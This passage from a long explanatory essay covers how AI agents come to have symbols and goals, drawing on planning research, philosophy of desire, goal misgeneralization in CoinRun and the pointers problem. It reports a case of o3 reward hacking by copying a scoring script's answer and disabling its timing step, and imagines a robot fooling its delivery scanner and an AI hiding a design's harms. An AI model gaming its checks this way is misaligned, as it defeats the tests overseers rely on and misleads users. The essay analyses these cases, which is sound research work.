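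Cojocariu uses "grounding" in another sense, to mean something organisms achieve through lived experience of a world that matters to them. On this view, simple minds can have grounding without representing anything, and a language model could lack it even if its state for "door" referred to doors. Cojocariu also concludes that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from great skill with words, whereas Bender and Koller hoped that a hard enough question would expose the octopus. Li and colleagues went beyond questions and answers by changing the model's internal states and observing what happened. This is a better way to find out what those states do, but it wouldn't reveal whether the model had any experience.

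## Plan symbols built from an agent's own skills

Because the delivery robot can act, it has a source of symbols that a chatbot trained on text lacks. Suppose it can push a door open, drive through a doorway and put down a parcel. To plan a delivery, it has to know when each of these actions will work and what each will change. In *From Skills to Symbols*, Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018) proved that this requirement determines which distinctions a planning agent has to make. The theories of reference discussed so far assume that an agent has a state such as "door open" and try to explain what it is about. This result helps explain why an agent would have such a state.

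### A lock that needs four variables

Konidaris and colleagues imagine a robot that has to fetch a key and open a lock. In one version the robot moves around a small grid, in another the grid is much larger, and in a third it is a real machine with cameras and motors. If the robot has to plan every small movement, each version is harder than the one before. But suppose it already has four skills:

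| Skill | What must be true before | What it makes true |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the key | Nothing | The robot is near the key |
| Pick up the key | The robot is near the key | The robot holds the key |
| Go to the lock | Nothing | The robot is next to the lock |
| Use the key | The robot is next to the lock and holds the key | The lock is open |

All three versions then become the same easy problem, which the robot can solve with four yes/no variables: near the key, next to the lock, holding the key, and lock open. These have at most 2⁴ = 16 combinations of values, whether the robot's camera has a hundred pixels or a million. Better sensors and a bigger room make it harder to build the skills, but not to plan with them.

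Reinforcement learning researchers call a skill of this kind an option and define it by a policy, a starting set and a stopping condition. The policy determines the robot's movements from moment to moment. The starting set contains every state in which the skill can run, where a state is a complete low-level description of the situation, such as a list of camera and joint readings. The stopping condition gives, for each state the robot reaches, the probability that the skill ends there.

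A symbol is the name of a set of these states, together with a test for membership:

Z = {s : test(s) = true}.

The symbol "at table 13" names all the states in which the robot is close enough to that table, and the robot can test whether it is in one of them. Logical words correspond to operations on sets. "And" takes the states two sets share, "or" combines two sets, and "not" takes everything outside a set. Harnad had admitted that his detectors could not supply these words.

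### Why a planner needs preconditions and effects

Suppose the robot plans to push open the post room door and then drive through. It may know only that its starting state belongs to some set Z₀. It is certain to be able to push the door if and only if every state in Z₀ is in the starting set of "push". Pushing could leave the robot in any state in a new set, Z₁, and it is certain to be able to drive through if and only if every state in Z₁ is in the starting set of "drive through". If the door sometimes swings back, Z₁ includes a state with the door closed, and the plan might fail.

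The same reasoning works for any number of skills. Write Iᵢ for the starting set of the plan's i-th skill, and Zᵢ for all the states in which that skill could leave the agent:

Zᵢ = {s′ : Pr(s′ | s, skill i) > 0 for some s in Zᵢ₋₁}.

A plan with n skills is certain to run if and only if

Zᵢ₋₁ ⊆ Iᵢ for every i from 1 to n.

Konidaris and colleagues treat the goal as an extra skill that does nothing and can start only in states where the goal holds. If the agent adds this skill to the end of a plan, the plan reaches the goal exactly when the added skill can start.

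So an agent can judge any plan if it has a precondition symbol for each skill, naming the set of states where the skill can start, and a way to name the states each skill can produce. It also needs the distinctions these symbols draw. If its representation described a state with the door open and a state with the door closed in the same way, the agent would have to make the same judgment about driving through in both, and it would be wrong in one of them.

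This doesn't show that every capable agent plans with symbols. A robot that only reacts to what is in front of it never judges a plan, and a robot that considers only a few plans needs fewer distinctions. A planner also doesn't have to predict exactly where each skill will leave it. A robot hand that moves to a button may stop slightly to the left or right, depending on where it came from. If it can press the button from either position, one symbol can represent both. Planning therefore requires certain distinctions, but an agent could draw them with many different vocabularies.

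If a skill sent every starting state to its own arbitrary end state, the agent could describe the results only by listing them, and it would gain no useful vocabulary. But engineers usually build skills that lead from many starting points to a narrow range of outcomes, which a single effect symbol can describe. Many skills also change only part of the state. Putting down a parcel leaves the doors as they were, so the skill's effect symbol can ignore the doors. A skill like "go through the door you are facing" leads to different rooms from different places, but the agent can treat it as several skills, one for each door.

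### From exact sets to probabilities

Konidaris and colleagues first applied the method to a simulated playroom, which the agent perceives through 33 continuous measurements. The agent has an eye, a hand and a marker, and 20 skills for moving them to objects and using those objects. The hardest task was to make a monkey cry out, which happens only if a ball hits a bell while the music is on and the lights are off. The music button works only with the lights on, so the agent has to turn them on and later off again. The researchers described the skills' starting sets and effects by hand, and a program turned these descriptions into 20 symbols. A standard planner using these symbols found a plan in under 3 milliseconds, while a simpler planner that worked with the sets themselves took about 3 seconds.

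The method failed when the agent had to learn the sets from experience. Moving the hand to the green button leaves it within 0.05 units of the button, and pressing works from exactly that range. But in one learned test, the upper limit for pressing was about 0.046. The movement could then end in states outside the starting set for pressing, so a planner would reject a plan that always worked.

Symbols defined as sets don't allow for error in a learned boundary or distinguish rare outcomes from common ones. They also show only whether a plan is certain to run, and few real plans are. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, in *Symbol Acquisition for Probabilistic High-Level Planning*, therefore replaced sets with probabilities. A precondition symbol gives the probability that a skill can start in each state, which allows for the agent's uncertainty about states it has never tried. An effect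 symbol is a probability distribution over the states in which a skill may leave the agent. If the hand is equally likely to stop anywhere within 0.05 units of the button, the learned test wrongly excludes about 4% of that range. A planner using probabilities would give the plan a 96% chance of running instead of rejecting it.

For a longer plan, the agent multiplies the chances of the separate steps:

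Pr(plan runs) = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ, where eᵢ = ∫ Pr(s in Iᵢ) Zᵢ₋₁(s) ds.

Here Zᵢ₋₁ is the distribution of states the agent expects after the earlier steps have worked, and eᵢ is the chance that the next skill can start from there. Long plans need very reliable skills. If each of 42 steps has a 95% chance of working, the whole plan's chance is only 0.95⁴², or about 12%.

The Treasure Game is a computer game with ladders, doors and a locked-up treasure. The shortest plan that wins it has 42 steps, each using one skill. An agent with nine skills tried them at random 4,000 times. It learned 30 symbols and 345 rules, and could then plan the whole game in 181 milliseconds. Some of the rules were false but harmless. From its experience with the highest ladder, the agent inferred that it could climb down from anywhere at that height, including places filled with solid concrete. It could never reach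 those places, so it never discovered the mistake.

### A robot that learned "cupboard open"

Konidaris and colleagues then used the probabilistic method on a real robot with two arms and a depth camera. The robot had to move a bottle between a cooler and a cupboard, and it couldn't open either while holding the bottle. A switch outside the cupboard controlled a bright light inside. The robot couldn't see the bottle in the cupboard when the light was on, and the open cupboard door blocked the switch. Nobody wrote these constraints into the skills. The robot's state was 30 numbers that recorded its position, joint angles and a compressed three-dimensional picture of the cupboard and cooler. The robot learned its symbols and rules from 167 uses of its skills, which the researchers chose by hand.

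The program named one symbol "symbol5". When the researchers drew sample states from the symbol's probability distribution, the pictures showed a cupboard with its door open. In the robot's rules, opening the cupboard makes symbol5 true, and symbol5 must be true before the robot can close the cupboard or pick up a bottle inside it. When the researchers asked the robot to move the bottle from the cooler to the cupboard, it found a plan in 5 milliseconds. The robot opened the cooler but left the bottle there while it went to turn off the light and open the cupboard, because it needed both hands for the cupboard door.

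The robot also learned that driving to the cupboard flips the light switch about 4% of the time. This came from a compression error in a single recording, so an agent can draw false conclusions about causes even from its own interventions.

People added the label "cupboard open" only after the robot had learned the symbol, and they could check the label against the pictures. The planner applies its rules about symbol5 without using the pictures, much like the program with G17 in place of "DOOR-OPEN". But before each step, the robot uses its latest sensor data to determine which symbols hold, so symbol5 is also connected to something outside the rules.

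The connection is to sensor data, though, so the distality problem remains. By definition, a symbol names a set or distribution of low-level states. If these states are sensor records, then symbol5 is about the records, and the theorem gives no reason to think it is about the door instead. The records may not match the door, because the robot, while at the cooler, assumed that the cupboard still looked as it had when the robot left. If someone had closed the cupboard in the meantime, symbol5 would have fitted the stored picture but not the door.

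We could call this an error because the robot's arm needs a real opening to reach through, but that argument comes from Millikan's reasoning about the systems that use a representation, not from the theorem. The argument is also weaker here than for the frog. The robot judged that it could pick up the bottle if its camera could see a printed tag within reach, so the data about when the skill could start were partly data about the camera.

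The method also assumes that the state contains everything that matters to the skills. In the apartment building's lobby at night, an open door and a clean glass door produce the same camera readings. Our robot would learn only how often driving through works in these cases, and it would have no symbol for the glass.

### Agents that invent their own planning symbols

Later researchers have tried to learn symbols with less help, or to guarantee that imperfect ones do little harm. In *Skill-Driven Neurosymbolic State Abstractions*, Ahmetoglu, James and colleagues (2025) first group states by which skills can start in them, then split any group in which the same skill has clearly different results. In one example, an agent moves left or right along a row of six positions, each of which it sees as a handwritten digit. Grouping by available skills gives only three groups, because the agent can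 move both ways from every position except the two ends. Further splitting separates all six.

Small differences may remain within a group. Suppose that a state's rewards differ from the group's by at most ε_R, and its outcome probabilities by at most ε_T in total. Ahmetoglu and colleagues show that the agent's estimate of a skill's long-term value is then wrong by at most

(ε_R + γV_max ε_T) / (1 − γ),

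where V_max is the highest possible value and γ is the weight the agent gives to rewards one step later. With ε_R = 0, ε_T = 0.01, γ = 0.95 and V_max = 1, this limit is 0.19. The guarantee is useful only if the groups are very uniform or the agent doesn't look far ahead.

Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, trained a system on pictures taken before and after each action. The system received a number for each action but no description of what it did. It sorted the pictures into abstract states, and a solver then looked for yes/no variables, preconditions and effects that would explain the recorded changes. A classifier then learned to read the variables from new pictures. The system found all 16 states of a block-stacking task, using 9 variables, and all 101 recorded states of a simulated dinner table, using 35.

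On photographs of a real table, the sorting stage produced 111 states when there were only 71. The solver merged the duplicates because they behaved alike under the robot's actions. Plans made with the resulting symbols reached the goal every time, while plans that only followed the recorded transitions reached it 93.5% of the time. Ajith and Chamzas note that many sets of variables could satisfy the solver's basic constraints. The solver selects for sets that give each action few effects and preconditions.

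A foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data, can suggest symbols in words. In *SkillWrapper* (Yang, Hedegaard and colleagues, 2025), a robot tries out its skills and looks for two attempts that its current symbols cannot explain, such as one stacking attempt that succeeded and one that failed when it expected the same result from both. It shows the pair to GPT-5, which proposes a new symbol to tell them apart. The system keeps the symbol only if it helps explain the whole record of attempts. Yang and colleagues tested the method on 50 problems in a simulated kitchen, including 10 that a good planner should recognise as impossible.

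| Method | Easy problems solved | Hard problems solved | Impossible problems recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols and rules written by an expert | 81% | 58% | 100% |
| Simulator's built-in symbols, learned rules | 79% | 22% | 42% |
| SkillWrapper | 74% | 40% | 100% |
| Model invents symbols from all the images in batches | 23% | 2% | 63% |
| SkillWrapper with randomly chosen practice | 4% | 0% | 100% |

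The model did much worse when it invented symbols without comparing successes and failures, so much of its performance depended on the outcomes of the robot's skills. The perfect score on impossible problems is less impressive, because the version with random practice also achieved it while finding almost no plans. The robot's successes and failures determine whether the system keeps a SkillWrapper symbol, but GPT-5 writes the symbol's description and judges from an image whether the description is true. The symbol's connection to the kitchen therefore depends partly on what GPT-5 learned from people.

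In all of these systems, the robot already had its skills, so someone worried about borrowed meaning could object that whoever designed the skills also chose the distinctions. Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026), in *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, reduce this dependence on the designer with an agent that learns skills and symbols together from images. When the agent sees something unusually new, it compares the image with more familiar ones from the same attempt and finds the few parts responsible for the novelty. It then builds a test for only those parts and practises until it can make the test come out true again. If picking up a key caused the novelty, for example, the agent can ignore where everything else was.

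In domains including *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game with very rare rewards, this agent explored faster than agents without skills and faster than one whose tests compared whole images. The agent's tests still compare patches of an image with a stored example, so they could be symbols about images at least as plausibly as symbols about keys.

New symbols can also make further skills possible. *Constructing Abstraction Hierarchies Using a Skill-Symbol Loop* (Konidaris, 2015) describes an agent that learns some skills, builds symbols for planning with them, and then learns new skills in terms of those symbols. Each round gives the agent a more abstract description of its environment. Our robot might progress this way from moving its wheels to passing through doorways, and then to visiting whole floors.

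### Differences that make no difference to the skills

The symbols an agent needs depend on its skills, even if its environment stays the same. In an example from Konidaris and colleagues, a robot that can drive to the middle of each wall needs symbols such as "at the left wall". If the same robot instead follows the walls until it reaches a corner or a door, it needs symbols for corners. Similarly, a skill for closing doors gives our robot a reason to distinguish an open door from an archway, which it can't close. The robot then has a use for the symbol "open door", which the selection accounts did not clearly provide.

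Ajith and Chamzas assign two situations to the same abstract state if they are "interchangeable for planning", meaning that the same actions are possible in both, those actions have the same abstract outcomes, and both situations satisfy the same goals. People may still care about differences between such situations. For example, a robot can leave a parcel on the doormat or on a resident's flowers. If its remaining deliveries go equally well either way, its skills give it no reason to represent the flowers.

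The robot with the cupboard shows how keeping so few symbols can go wrong. It had no symbol for whether the bottle was in the cupboard, because in its experience a bottle that was in neither the cooler nor its gripper was always in the cupboard. If someone had taken the bottle home, the robot's rules would have implied that it could pick the bottle up from an empty cupboard.

Yang and colleagues found that their system invented symbols mainly to explain when skills could start. Symbols of that kind would not have captured the result of spreading peanut butter, because no other skill depended on it. The system could represent that result only because it also looked for effects that distinguish successful attempts from failed ones. This rule covers a skill's intended result, but not a side effect, such as crumbs on the floor, that occurs whether or not the skill succeeds.

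A vocabulary can also omit differences that matter to the skills themselves. *Learning Neuro-Symbolic Skills for Bilevel Planning* (2022) gives the example of a robot that presses buttons with a stick. The symbol for holding the stick doesn't record the robot's grip, which may determine whether it can reach a button. The robot should therefore be ready to try several plans that look equally good in its symbols. In a physics simulation of the dinner-table task, Ajith and Chamzas found that their robot could recover from a dropped object if the object landed in one of the usual places, but couldn't continue if it landed between them, because no learned state fitted the scene.

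Goals can add distinctions that the other skills don't require. Because the theorem treats a goal as a final skill, a robot whose goal is "parcel on the doormat" has to distinguish the doormat from the flowers. But the goal has to be a set of states that the robot can test for. If an authorised delivery and an unauthorised one leave the robot in the same low-level state, it can't distinguish them by any such test, whatever skills it has.

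## What an agent's goal representation is about

In the planning systems just described, a goal is a set of states that the robot can test for. But a belief could use the same test, such as whether the parcel is at flat 12, and the delivery robot should treat beliefs and goals differently when they don't match the building. If it believes the door is open and the door is closed, it should change the belief. If its goal is "parcel delivered" and the parcel is still in its gripper, it should move the parcel.

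Philosophers call this difference direction of fit. Elizabeth Anscombe illustrated it in 1957 with a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and he comes home with margarine, he has made a mistake, and he can't fix it by changing the list. If the detective wrote "butter", the mistake is in the record, and changing the word corrects it. A belief is like the detective's record, while a goal is like the shopping list. A goal's satisfaction condition is the state of affairs that would count as achieving it.

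According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), philosophers disagree about what the comparison literally means. Perhaps beliefs ought to match the world and the world ought to match desires, but it is odd to think a building ought to match a robot's goals. A causal version suits the robot better. On this version, the world tends to cause true beliefs, and desires tend to cause the world to satisfy them. *Pleasure and Desire* rejects the usual view. It argues that desires represent how good or bad an option would be for the organism, so they can be correct or incorrect, as beliefs can. Many trained agents contain something similar, an estimate of how much reward a situation will lead to. But we would still have to explain which outcome's value the agent is estimating.

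Whatever direction of fit is, it creates a problem for causal theories of content. A delivery can't activate the goal of making it, since the goal comes first and the delivery may never happen. A message from the dispatcher does activate the goal, but nobody thinks the goal is about the message. Correlation gives a worse answer, because the robot has the goal only while the parcel is undelivered, which makes the goal an excellent sign that the parcel is not at flat 12. The goal is also a less reliable sign that the parcel will soon be there, but only because of what the goal makes the robot do. So to explain what the goal is about, we have to look at what it contains, how the robot acquired it, or what effects it has.

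### Contents, reinforcement and effects

A goal might inherit its content from the symbols it contains. If the robot has a symbol that means the parcel is at flat 12, it can use that symbol in a belief that the parcel is there or in a goal that it should be there. Whatever would make the belief true would satisfy the goal. This account covers goals the robot never achieves and goals that are new to it. When someone sends the robot to flat 31 for the first time, its goal is about flat 31 because it contains the robot's map symbol for that flat.

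Inheritance also helps explain how goals combine. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a rat that could have either of two goals. One is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, and the other is to reach the same big cheese and a small pink one. If we average the two routes, the rat may walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. If we combine the goals first and then work out a route, the rat collects all three. To combine goals this way, an agent needs goals that have parts and are separate from the behaviour they produce.

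But a goal also inherits any problem with its symbols. If the robot's symbol for a delivery is really about a scanner reading, so is its goal. We also need to explain what makes a state a goal rather than a belief, since both can contain the same symbols. An agent that learned only from rewards may have no separate symbols for a goal to contain.

Alternatively, a goal might be about the outcomes that reinforced it. Timothy Schroeder, developing a view of Dretske's, holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive learning from reward. This presupposes representations of the thing desired, so it can't fully explain where their content comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes the odd consequence that a creature unable to move or feel could still want sunny days. The theory also has trouble with robots whose learning is switched off before they are put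 to work. Such a robot would have no desires, even while it was delivering parcels.

A version that looks only at the past avoids this result, because it takes the goal to be about whatever outcome earned the rewards that strengthened it. The robot can then have a goal even if it now fails every day to achieve it. But past rewards don't explain why the robot's goal on its first trip to flat 31 is about that flat.

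The remaining option is that a goal is about the outcomes it reliably produces. On the simplest theory of this kind, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that bring it about, which implies that people who stutter desire to stutter. On a more careful version, to desire an outcome is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. Dennis Stampe objected that a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will cause a double fault may serve exactly that way without wanting to double fault. Millikan and Papineau can answer by appealing to function, since causing double faults isn't the function of the player's belief.

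In *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, Ward (2026) asks when a state that directs behaviour represents anything. The heart's contractions distribute oxygen, but we wouldn't say they tell the blood to do so. Ward argues that a directive state represents an outcome only if it can bring about that outcome through different behaviours. Someone who intends to get a missing ingredient for dinner might go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden. A nerve cell in the spine that can only make one muscle contract doesn't represent the contraction. The state's contribution must also be specific, meaning roughly that small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome. States that keep a person balanced help them throw a ball, but don't represent throwing.

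Our robot's goal passes both tests. The robot can take another corridor if the first is blocked, and changing "12" to "14" in the goal changes where the parcel ends up. The tests also exclude most side effects. Every trip drains the battery, but if the trip became shorter, the robot wouldn't look for another way to drain it. The command that turns the left wheel is more like the nerve cell.

If a goal is about the outcome it produces, a goal that never succeeds has nothing to be about. For example, if the dispatcher sends the robot to a demolished flat, the robot will search for it and fail. We can say that the robot is doing what it believes would get the parcel there, but then the goal's content depends on the content of the robot's beliefs. People also seem to have desires that no action could satisfy, such as a desire that pi be a rational number, though a defender of the outcome-based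 account could call these wishes rather than desires.

For an agent that plans with separate symbols, the best account probably combines inheritance with effects. The symbols determine which outcome the goal specifies, and the goal's influence on behaviour makes it a goal rather than a belief. For a network in which nobody has identified such symbols, we can infer what the goal is about only from the network's training and behaviour, and these can suggest different outcomes.

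### The form of a goal and its meaning

In reinforcement learning, engineers usually specify a goal with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step the agent takes. Abel and Ho compare a reward function to the form of a sentence, and argue that its meaning is a preference over policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A single reward, such as 7, has no meaning by itself. Multiplying every reward by ten, for example, changes the numbers but not the agent's preferences.

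Goals with different forms can therefore have the same meaning. Suppose a runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours adds a daily reward for running faster than the day before. This changes the goal's meaning, because the runner could collect endless rewards by repeatedly slowing down and speeding up. Adding a matching penalty for getting slower restores the original preferences, because the cycle then earns no net reward. The form can still matter in practice. "Cook at home more" and "eat out less" may favour the same behaviour, but it is easier to start planning from a dish to cook than from all the restaurants to avoid.

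Some preferences cannot be expressed as rewards for single steps. Suppose our robot repeatedly passes through two corridors and can keep left or right in each. The residents don't mind which side it chooses, as long as it is the same in both corridors. Of the four possible policies, they therefore rank left in both (LL) and right in both (RR) above left then right (LR) and right then left (RL).

Assume that the side the robot chooses has no effect on which corridor it enters next. Write m₁ and m₂ for the expected number of visits to each corridor, with later visits counting for less if the robot discounts the future. These numbers are the same for all four policies. Write r₁(L) for the reward for keeping left in the first corridor, and so on. The policies then have these values:

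| Policy | Total value | Example with m₁ = m₂ = 1 and a reward of 1 for each left |
|---|---|---|
| LL | m₁r₁(L) + m₂r₂(L) | 2 |
| RR | m₁r₁(R) + m₂r₂(R) | 0 |
| LR | m₁r₁(L) + m₂r₂(R) | 1 |
| RL | m₁r₁(R) + m₂r₂(L) | 1 |

Adding the first two rows gives the same four terms as adding the last two, so

V(LL) + V(RR) = V(LR) + V(RL).

If LL and RR were each worth more than both LR and RL, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right. So no choice of rewards gives the residents' ranking. Making the reward also depend on the next corridor doesn't help, because the robot's choice of side doesn't affect that either.

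In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) use the opposite case, in which the agent should take each action in exactly one state. They also generated random tasks in small environments, defining each task as a set of acceptable policies. In nearly every setting they tried, rewards could not express some of the tasks. The limitation depends on how we describe the state. If the robot's state also records which side it took last time, we can reward it for taking the same side again.

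Preferences over policies alone do not determine what a goal refers to. In a building where the delivery scanner never fails and nobody can fool it, a goal about deliveries and a goal about scanner readings rank every policy the same way. They have the same meaning in Abel and Ho's sense, although they are about different things. In a building with a faulty scanner, the two goals rank some policies differently. Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

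### The coin and the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game that researchers use to test trained agents. In 2022 it became the standard example of training that fails to separate two possible goals. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent that starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. It earned 10 points for collecting a coin and none for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

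An agent that ignores the coin still runs into it fairly often. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels and tested it with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The study suggests that this small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept moving right past it.

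This is the disjunction problem in a new form. In training, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level always happened together, so the training levels could not distinguish the two goals. The theories of goal content differ on what the agent was doing when it ran past the coin. By the rules of the game, touching the coin caused the reward and reaching the end did not. If a goal is about what reinforced it, the agent's goal was the coin and the agent failed, but if a goal is about what it reliably produces, the agent's goal was the end of the level and the agent succeeded.

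We could try to defend the first description by attributing a false belief to the agent. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a man called Ben who takes a can of anchovies from a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think the can contains it. Similarly, the CoinRun agent might want the coin and believe that coins are always at the end. An agent can also want one thing as a means to another, as when someone gets vaccinated only to avoid the flu.

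The agent's internal estimates count against this defence. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated future reward. Using 950 images, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and that a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. If the agent had wanted the coin, seeing one within reach should have raised the estimate. So the second description fits better, and reinforcement can explain why an agent has a goal without determining what the goal is about.

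Even "the end of the level" may be too simple a description of the agent's goal. Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end permeable. The critic gave its highest estimates to positions just before the wall, but all 114 times the agent reached the wall, the actor went through it and kept going right. The actor seems to have learned to move right, and the critic to value being at the wall. The agent may therefore have no single goal.

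Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to collect keys and open chests, rewarding it only for opening chests. Training had twice as many chests as keys, and the test reversed that ratio. In the test, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need. It also sometimes spent the rest of a game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying. This behavior also raises the distality problem again, because a goal that seems to be about keys may be about anything on the screen that looks like a key.

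### Deliveries and scanner readings

The distality problem is more serious when the image or reading also earns the reward. When our robot leaves a parcel at flat 12, a scanner registers it, a database records the delivery, and the robot's training program adds a point. The robot's goal could be about any link in this chain. As long as delivering a parcel is the only way to get a scanner reading, the robot will behave the same way whichever link that is. If it learns that it can hold the label up to the scanner and drive off with the parcel, its behaviour will depend on which link the goal is about.

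METR, an organisation that tests AI models, documented a case of this kind in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025). METR asked OpenAI's o3 model to write a faster version of a program. A scoring script timed the new version and compared its output with the right answer. In one attempt, o3's code searched the scoring script for the answer the script had already worked out, and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a step that the script needed to measure the time correctly. When METR asked o3 whether the user intended behaviour like this, o3 said no.

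The model's answer suggests that it could represent the fast program the user wanted and distinguish it from a high score. It still produced the high score, so the failure was not due to a missing symbol. This is evidence against the hope that good belief symbols will automatically give an agent the right goals. Inheritance explains how a goal can be about fast programs, but not why the agent should have that goal instead of one about scores.

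This doesn't show that getting high scores was o3's final goal. The score may have been a means to something else, or the code may have come from a habit of making tests pass, without any representation of a final goal. Ward's test would help separate these possibilities. If we block one way of getting the score and the model finds another, a goal about scores becomes more plausible than a habit. Experiments on the model's internal states could also provide evidence.

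### The pointers problem

In the scanner case, we assume that we know what the resident wants and that the robot has ended up with a different goal. In *The Pointers Problem*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that it is hard even to specify what an AI should learn in order to pursue someone's goals.

People mostly care about things they infer rather than observe. A parent wants a child to be happy, for example, but can't observe happiness directly. Statisticians call a variable latent when a model uses it to explain observations but it is not itself observed. Wentworth considers an idealised person who has a model of the world with variables X and chooses actions to maximise E[u(X)], the expected value of a utility function u. The person can only estimate u(X) but cares about u(X) itself, just as the parent wants the child to be happy and not just to seem happy.

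Suppose an AI tries to learn a person's goals by showing them pictures of possible worlds and asking them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if they notice mass graves in the news pictures, but they don't notice a genocide that the pictures leave out. The AI may conclude that the person wants any genocide to stay out of the news. It would then have learned what raises the person's estimate of a world, just as our robot might learn what raises the scanner's count.

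Having the AI pursue the real thing instead of the estimate may not work, because the real thing is defined by a variable in the person's model, and this variable may not correspond to anything. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, but there are no ghosts for the AI to help. The AI inherits the person's mistakes if it uses their model of the world, but a better model may lack the variables they care about. The pointers problem is Wentworth's name for the problem of finding what, if anything, these variables correspond to.

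Behaviour doesn't solve the problem, because people's choices depend only on their estimates. Someone can also care about the happiness of strangers whom their choices will never affect, so their behaviour never reveals that concern. De Font-Reaulx is more optimistic about inferring values that people have never shown. We can be confident that a stranger doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, because we know that the stranger wants to stay healthy and that scorpions sting. This is a good way to infer one value from another, but it assumes that we already know what "healthy" and "scorpion" pick out in the stranger's model.

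One objection is that a capable AI will understand perfectly well what people mean by words such as "tree" and "happy". This is much easier to believe now than when Wentworth wrote, and for most everyday words such understanding probably removes much of the difficulty of finding the right referent. Wentworth replied that the AI also has to act on that understanding. Suppose an AI wants someone to press a button, and they promise to do so in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what they want and could still supply a design with harmful side effects that they won't notice until after they have pressed the button. The o3 case is similar.

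### When the agent's model of the world changes

An agent can face the pointers problem with its own goals if it learns a better model of the world. Suppose our robot's first model had only two places for a parcel, "in the gripper" and "at the flat", and its goal was the second. After an update, the model distinguishes the resident's hands, the doormat, a locker downstairs and the neighbour's flat. The robot has to determine which of these count as a delivery, but its old goal doesn't specify which. In a worse case, the new model might have nothing that corresponds to the old symbol, as when somebody who cared about ghosts stops believing in them.

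If the goal gets its content from the robot's symbols, replacing the symbols may also replace the goal. Training history stays the same when the model changes, but it may not settle what the goal is. If every parcel in training went on a doormat, the rewards don't determine whether a locker would have counted. Defining the goal by what the robot does after the update would mean that the robot could never make a mistake in carrying over its old goal. If it started leaving parcels in lockers, we would have to conclude that lockers are now part of the goal.

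Abel and Ho's account of meaning suggests that a change of model preserves a goal if the agent ranks its policies in the same order as before. In their example, a driver leaves bike paths out of a mental map of the town. The driver's goal stays the same because cars can't use the paths, so the best route doesn't change. This test is useful when the new model only adds or removes irrelevant detail. But our robot's update lets it consider policies it couldn't describe before, such as using the lockers, so there is no earlier ranking of them to preserve. Similarly, Wentworth observes that genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's model of the world at all.

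A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that a general method for translating goals shouldn't be imposed from outside. People have often found out that something they valued doesn't exist, the commenter said, and an AI should learn which ways of dealing with this they would endorse. This seems right about whose judgement should count, and for our robot it means asking the resident about the locker. But the resident's answer would settle what the goal should be from now on, and the goal may not have had any definite content about lockers before.

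### What more varied experience would fix

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. An agent that ignored the coin and ran to the end would still have hit about half of those randomly placed coins by accident, so it would have lost only about 1% of the available reward. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find coins anywhere in it.

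A little variety isn't always enough, however. Langosco and colleagues also trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. With variety, an agent that pursues the wrong goal gets less reward in training, but whether it learns the right goal also depends on which is easier to learn.

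Variety can also make things worse if the reward tracks something other than the intended goal. Suppose we train our robot with scanners that sometimes miss a parcel and sometimes register one that isn't there. Deliveries and scanner readings no longer always coincide, as with the coin and the end of the level. But if the scanner still supplies the reward, training will favour the goal "scanner says delivered" even more strongly than before. The extra levels helped in CoinRun because the game always rewarded getting the coin.

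Variety favours real deliveries only if the reward depends on whether the parcel arrived, even when the scanner is wrong. An engineer could have people visit some of the flats and correct the robot's score. A robot that fools the scanner would then lose reward whenever someone checks. But the corrected score is still a measurement, and a goal of satisfying every check would earn as much reward as a goal of delivering parcels. Adding independent checks makes it harder to satisfy them all without delivering the parcels, so the two goals will usually lead to the same behaviour. They could still lead to different behaviour if the robot later found a way to deceive all the checks at once.

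More experience doesn't help with every difficulty. The residents want the robot to keep to one side, but a reward for single steps can't express this unless the robot's state includes a record of the side it took before, however many corridors it passes through. Experience also can't supply a referent for a goal about ghosts, or determine whether leaving a parcel in a locker counts as a delivery if nobody has ever had a view about it. And if the goal is to make only authorised deliveries, experience with varied parcels and doors will help only if something in the robot's training depends on who gave permission.

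## Evidence on goals and plans inside language-model agents

So far, the delivery robot's goal has been a single state inside a single network. In an agent built on a language model, several parts could hold the goal. Suppose our robot runs on such a model, whose parameters stay fixed while it works. Its prompt contains a description of the job and a message from the dispatcher, "take this to flat 12". A memory file lists the parcels the robot has delivered. The model acts by calling tools, such as a command that drives the robot to a given place. Each command returns text or images, which become part of the prompt for the next step.

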